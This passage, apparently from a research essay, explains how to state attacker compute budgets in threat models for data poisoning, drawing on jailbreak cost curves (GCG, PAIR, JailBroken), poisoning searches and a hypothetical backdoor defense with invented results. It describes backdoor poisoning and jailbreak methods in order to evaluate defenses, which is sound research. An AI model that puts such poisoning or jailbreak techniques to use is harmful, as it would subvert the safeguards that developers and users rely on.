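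A provenance record can show which website a page came from, but not that the page is harmless, and a patient attacker can build up a respectable source. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends checking the origin and integrity of training data, but says researchers still need to find ways to do this at scale. These checks are most practical for data from a manageable number of suppliers, such as the examples developers buy for post-training, and least practical for billions of web pages.

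Access controls are the better purchase when the cheapest attack avoids the training-time defense altogether. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company expects to lose $40 million a year to attacks on its models, with $30 million lost to outsiders who poison web data and $10 million to insiders who could replace the finished model. It has $10 million to spend on either a training-time defense or access controls. The defense would save $15 million by preventing half of the outsiders' damage, while access controls would save $8 million by preventing 80% of the insiders' damage, so the company should buy the defense. If attackers then learned to rehearse on small surrogate models and the defense prevented only a fifth of the outsiders' damage, it would save $6 million, and the company should buy access controls instead.

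## How to state a compute budget in a poisoning threat model

Choosing between a defense and access controls requires an estimate of how much compute an attacker needs to get past the defense. Designers often state that estimate in terms nobody can test. The friendly-noise paper, for example, calls adapting to its defense "computationally prohibitive". If another team broke the defense with 500 training runs, its designers could still reply that 500 runs are prohibitive.

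"A well-resourced attacker" is just as vague. The threat model in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes a "moderately well resourced" cybercrime group with limited money and time, but gives no figure for either. Even naming the type of attacker doesn't establish a budget. In *Security Without Detection*, a paper on protecting internet-connected devices, Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025) give organized crime a budget of $10,000 and 100 hijacked computers, while RAND's criminal syndicate has up to $1 million. A defense that costs $50,000 to break would stop organized crime under the first definition but not necessarily under RAND's.

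A testable claim states an amount of compute, a success rate and the test conditions. An example is "No attack that uses 100 full-size training runs succeeds more than 20% of the time." Designers can't prove this by trying attacks, because those attacks only give an upper bound on the compute an attacker needs. But anyone who reaches a 30% success rate with 80 runs under the same conditions has disproved it.

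### Choosing a unit

| Unit | Useful for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Victim-scale runs | Comparing the attacker's work with the victim's | The size of a run: 100 runs might cost $5,400 or $1.8 billion |
| Floating-point operations | Adding up different kinds of computation | Memory limits, and steps that have to happen in order |
| GPU-hours | Comparing an attack with the hardware someone owns | The type of processor and how efficiently the software uses it |
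| Dollars | Comparing an attack with a budget or an expected gain | The date, the rental price and any discount |

Floating-point operations are the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs on decimal numbers. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure compute this way because the count doesn't depend on the processor and can include both an attacker's gradient steps and calls to other models. Anyone can then convert the total into hours, energy or dollars. But Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that the count leaves out memory speed, delays and how well the work divides among processors.

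That last omission can matter more than money. Suppose an attacker used SAILS, the search method of Muhamed and colleagues, with 1,500 runs on a victim model that takes 90 days to train. The first 500 runs could happen in parallel, but the other 1,000 come in 100 rounds of ten, and each round uses the results of the one before. Even with the runs in each round done in parallel, the search would take about 25 years. The attacker could use fewer and larger rounds, perhaps with worse results. A budget should therefore include the longest chain of runs that must happen in order.

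A compute budget is best stated as the number of runs and the operations in one run, converted to dollars with a named processor, a price and a date. Readers can then update or correct the figure. Singh and colleagues estimate that their defense makes 10,000 attempts cost an attacker about $147, including $144 for waiting time. But their inputs of 13,000 requests, an eight-second delay per request and $50 per hour give a waiting cost of $1,444. Their compute figure of $3.20 should be 32 cents. Nearly all of the cost is therefore the value they assign to the attacker's time, though a program can wait unattended.

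### What counts toward the budget

The budget should include all the computation that went into preparing the attack:

$$B = \frac{F_{\text{full}} + F_{\text{surrogate}} + F_{\text{opt}} + F_{\text{check}}}{F_{\text{run}}}.$$

Each $F$ is a number of floating-point operations. The numerator adds up the compute for full-size rehearsals, surrogate runs, optimizing the poison, and checking whether each candidate worked. $F_{\text{run}}$ is one full-size run with the defense on, so $B$ is the budget in run equivalents. For example, an attacker might do 50 full-size runs and 1,000 surrogate runs that each take 4% as much compute, then use the equivalent of six runs on optimization and four on checks, which gives $B = 100$.

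Failed trials count toward the compute budget, because the attacker had to run them to find the one that worked. Runs used to tune the attack's settings count too. If finding the settings took 40 runs and the attack needs one rehearsal run, its first use takes 41 runs.

The compute an attacker uses to check the success rate is easy to overlook. In the full-size Llama experiments, each run takes more than four times as long if the attacker measures the success rate every time instead of once at the end. The attacker's compute budget does not include the runs that researchers do afterwards to score the finished attack.

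### Developing an attack and repeating it

If the 40 tuning runs produce settings that also work on other victims, the next attacker needs only one run. Smartcard security evaluators already separate these two kinds of work. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes "identification", which is creating and demonstrating an attack, from "exploitation", which is repeating it on another card by following written instructions.

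Evaluators score developing an attack and repeating it as separate phases, and give each phase points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. An attack that takes more than a month to develop gets five points for time. Repeating it adds no points for time if it takes less than an hour, and eight if it takes more than a month. ENISA assumes that the inventor shares everything with the next attacker, but notes that rival criminal groups may not.

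The final score is the sum of the scores for the two phases. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, a product that scores 16 to 20 points resists attackers of "basic" potential, and one that scores 25 to 30 resists attackers of "moderate" potential.

For poisoning, it would be better to report the compute needed to develop an attack separately from the compute needed to repeat it, because a large first figure can hide a small second one. Once someone publishes the code, other attackers need only the compute to repeat the attack. ENISA's guide has a rule for this, under which a new type of attack no longer gets points for its development after a date set by the certifiers.

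Before publication, the average cost per victim depends on the number of victims $v$:

$$\frac{C_{\text{dev}}}{v} + C_{\text{repeat}}.$$

If development costs $20,000 and each search costs $150, in line with the figures for SAILS, the attack costs $20,150 for one victim but $350 per victim for 100 victims.

Many papers report only the compute needed to repeat the attack, if they report any. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) attacks models that simulated robots use to predict the results of their actions. The paper names the graphics card and gives one to two hours for the attack's first stage and about ten minutes for the second. These figures are enough to estimate the compute for a repeat, but they don't include the experiments that led to the attack's design.

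### Curves of success against compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues developed their method for jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests. Researchers usually report the share of requests that succeed within a fixed number of queries. This gives the same score to a model that complies on the first query and one that complies on the tenth.

They argue that real attackers have limited compute and choose the attack that achieves the most with it. Raising the compute an attack needs could therefore protect a model even if the attack would still work. In their view, a defender should try to raise the "adversarial cost floor", the least compute with which an attack can succeed, until it deters realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

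To measure that cost, they vary the query limit $\lambda$ from one to ten. At each limit they record the share of requests that have succeeded, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$, and the average computation used per request, $\bar{C}(\lambda)$. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. The compute needed to reach a given risk $\tau$ is

$$C_{@\tau} = \min_{\lambda} \left\{ \bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge \tau \right\}.$$

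They set $\tau$ at 50% and tested three attacks. JailBroken puts the request into randomly chosen templates, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite it after each refusal. GCG adds a string of characters and improves it step by step, running 128 candidate strings through the model each time. A single GCG step can therefore take far more computation than a JailBroken query.

| Target model | Attack | Success within ten queries | Trillions of operations to reach 50% |
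|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 Base, 8 billion parameters | GCG | 100% | 59.3 |
| | PAIR | 100% | 11.2 |
| | JailBroken | 100% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | GCG | 99% | 20.0 |
| | JailBroken | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GCG | 73% | 399.7 |
| | JailBroken | 94% | 22.8 |

On Tulu 3 Base, the three attacks have identical scores after ten queries, but GCG needs 6.4 times as much compute as JailBroken to reach 50%. On Qwen2.5, GCG needs 20 times as much compute on the larger model as on the smaller one, while JailBroken needs only 2.8 times as much. Someone who measured only GCG would overestimate the compute needed to break the larger model by a factor of more than 17.

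These totals depend on Ehghaghi and colleagues' choice to count the compute of an eight-billion-parameter model that judges every answer. By their formula, ten JailBroken queries to the smallest target take at most about 3 trillion operations without the judge, so most of the 8.2 trillion must come from judging. (The figures aren't fully consistent, because the text lengths in the paper imply about 29 trillion operations for a single judgment.) An attacker who read the answers personally wouldn't need the judge, and JailBroken's compute would then grow much more than 2.8-fold with the larger model.

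The curve had a different shape when the team prepared GCG strings on a surrogate. For strings prepared on the smallest Qwen model and sent to one with eight billion parameters, success rose quickly with surrogate compute, then leveled off at about 15%. Two poisoning budgets of 100 run equivalents may therefore differ in value if one consists mostly of surrogate runs, so a report should state what share of the budget they make up.

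The paper lists the compute needed as infinite when an attack never reaches 50%. "Not reached within ten queries" would be more accurate, especially since the team tested no adaptive attacks.

### When one trial is a training run

A jailbreaker can stop as soon as the model answers, but a poisoner whose attack works in a trial training run still has to succeed on the victim's model, which will usually be trained with a different random seed. Researchers therefore can't report the best trial run as the attack's result.

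Suppose 100 sets of poisoned examples all have a true success rate of 40%, and the results of individual runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. The best of the 100 will score about 65% in the attacker's trial run, then average 40% on new victims. To avoid reporting the inflated score, researchers should measure success on new victims trained with seeds that the attacker never used.

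They should also repeat the whole search, since one search may get lucky. With $m$ independent searches and $r$ new victims for each, the estimated success rate at budget $b$ is

$$\hat{A}(b) = \frac{1}{mr} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{r} S\big(T_{d,i}(D \cup P_j(b))\big),$$

where $P_j(b)$ is the poison that search $j$ has found by the time it has used budget $b$, and $T_{d,i}$ is the defended training procedure with seed $i$. The compute needed for 50% success is the smallest budget at which $\hat{A}(b)$ reaches 50%.

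In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write that earlier researchers looked for faulty robustness tests by checking whether attacks did better with more compute. They warn that such checks are difficult to apply to language models and may need rethinking. In poisoning, more effort doesn't always help. When Muhamed and colleagues gave a gradient-based method 50,000 candidate examples instead of 900, the method's own scores rose but the attack's success rate fell from 36% to 16%. An attacker could go back to the smaller pool, so the curve should show the best attack that fits within each budget, even if that means switching methods.

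This testing is expensive for researchers. Five searches of 1,000 run equivalents, each scored on ten new victims at each of four budgets, take 5,200 runs. They would cost $31,200 at $6 per run and about $94 billion at $18 million per run. Designers of defenses for large models will therefore have to test on small models and label their claims about larger ones as extrapolation. Independent checks may also be rare, because Schwinn and colleagues expect that many researchers will lack the resources or incentive to re-test defenses for large language models.

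### The attacker's other limits

A compute budget means little without the rest of the threat model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. A presentation by NIST's Vassilev lists the capabilities as control over the training set, the model or the source code, and the ability to query the model. That list leaves out compute, but Schwinn and colleagues include it in their definition of what an attacker can do, alongside knowledge and limits on the changes the attacker may make.

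Several recent papers on poisoning specify the attacker's access in their threat models but not the attacker's compute budget. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, the attacker can add a few finetuning examples but can't change the training settings or the finished model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the attacker is an ordinary web user who can test text against public data filters. The threat model doesn't limit how many drafts the attacker may test, though an attacker who could test only ten would be much weaker than one who could test ten million.

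Omitting the compute budget is more serious when a defense survives. Zhu and colleagues give their attacker the clean data, the model architecture and knowledge of the defense. An attacker who rehearses 1,000 times would fit that description, but the adaptive attacks they tested used a surrogate trained for only a twentieth as long as the victim.

Some defenders don't need a compute limit. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything, including the model's parameters at every training step, but can change only a fixed number of examples. A proof that covers every allowed change holds no matter how much compute the attacker has.

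Other papers limit their claims by excluding certain attackers. *SAGE* (2026) describes a filter that compares training images with a small set of verified examples. It makes no claim against an attacker who knows that set, and leaves tests of adaptive attacks to future work. Singh and colleagues exclude nation-states with unlimited budgets. These limits make it easier to decide whether a later attack refutes the claim.

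In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) study attacks that plant false documents in databases that chatbots search, which requires no training. They argue that almost any attack can look effective if the attacker has full access, unlimited documents and unlimited computation, which is a reason to report several limits together. They therefore compare attacks on access, computation and stealth as well as success.

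A threat model should state the poison budget as a count as well as a percentage. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments contained about 420,000 tokens. One person could post that much text, although it sounds out of reach when described as "0.00016% of the data". The threat model should also give the number of releases and any feedback the attacker gets between them, since an attacker who can try every month may need to rehearse the attack less.

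### A template, filled in

The next two tables describe a hypothetical defense for a finetuned language model. All of the results are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Victim | Eight billion parameters, finetuned on 37 million tokens |
| One defended run | $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations; 3 GPU-hours on an H100 at a quarter of its peak speed; $6 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, December 2026 |
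| Defense overhead | 50% more compute; accuracy falls from 81% to 80% |
| Attacker's goal | A refusal whenever a secret phrase appears |
| Poison budget | 50 added examples, about 10,000 tokens |
| Knowledge and access | Knows the defense and training settings, but not the seed or data order; has similar clean data |
| Releases | One, with no feedback |
| Included in the budget | Full and surrogate runs, failed trials, tuning, optimization and the attacker's own checks |
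| Strongest attack tried | A learned search with the defense on; 60% of its compute goes to surrogate runs; longest chain is 40 runs |
| Development cost | 4,000 run equivalents ($24,000), not included in the budgets below |
| Attacker tier | The largest budget tested, $6,000, is within reach of RAND's second tier, a professional hacker |
| Limits | One model and one goal; no insiders, larger poison budgets or repeated releases |

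The success rates are averages over five searches, with ten new victims each. The undefended column uses the same number of GPU-hours, not the same number of runs.

| Run equivalents | GPU-hours | Cost | Success, undefended | Success, defended | Range across defended searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $6 | 38% | 3% | 0–7% |
| 10 | 30 | $60 | 55% | 8% | 3–15% |
| 100 | 300 | $600 | 76% | 27% | 16–41% |
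| 1,000 | 3,000 | $6,000 | 90% | 64% | 52–78% |

The defense raises the cost of reaching 50% success with this attack from between $6 and $60 to between $600 and $6,000. The tested budgets are too far apart to give a more exact figure. Someone with RAND's lowest budget of $1,000 could pay for about 167 run equivalents, so the defense would probably stop an amateur most of the time.

### A bad statement and its correction

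The designers of this defense might be tempted to write:

> Our defense makes adaptive poisoning computationally infeasible, even for well-resourced attackers.

The measurements support a different statement:

> An attacker who knew our defense and could add 50 examples in a single release succeeded 27% of the time with 100 run equivalents ($600 at December 2026 prices) and 64% of the time with 1,000 ($6,000). This was the strongest attack we tried, and a better one may need less compute. The defense adds 50% to training compute. We tested one eight-billion-parameter model and one backdoor, and we make no claim about insiders, larger poison budgets or repeated releases.

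The first statement is wrong as well as vague, since a professional hacker can pay $6,000.
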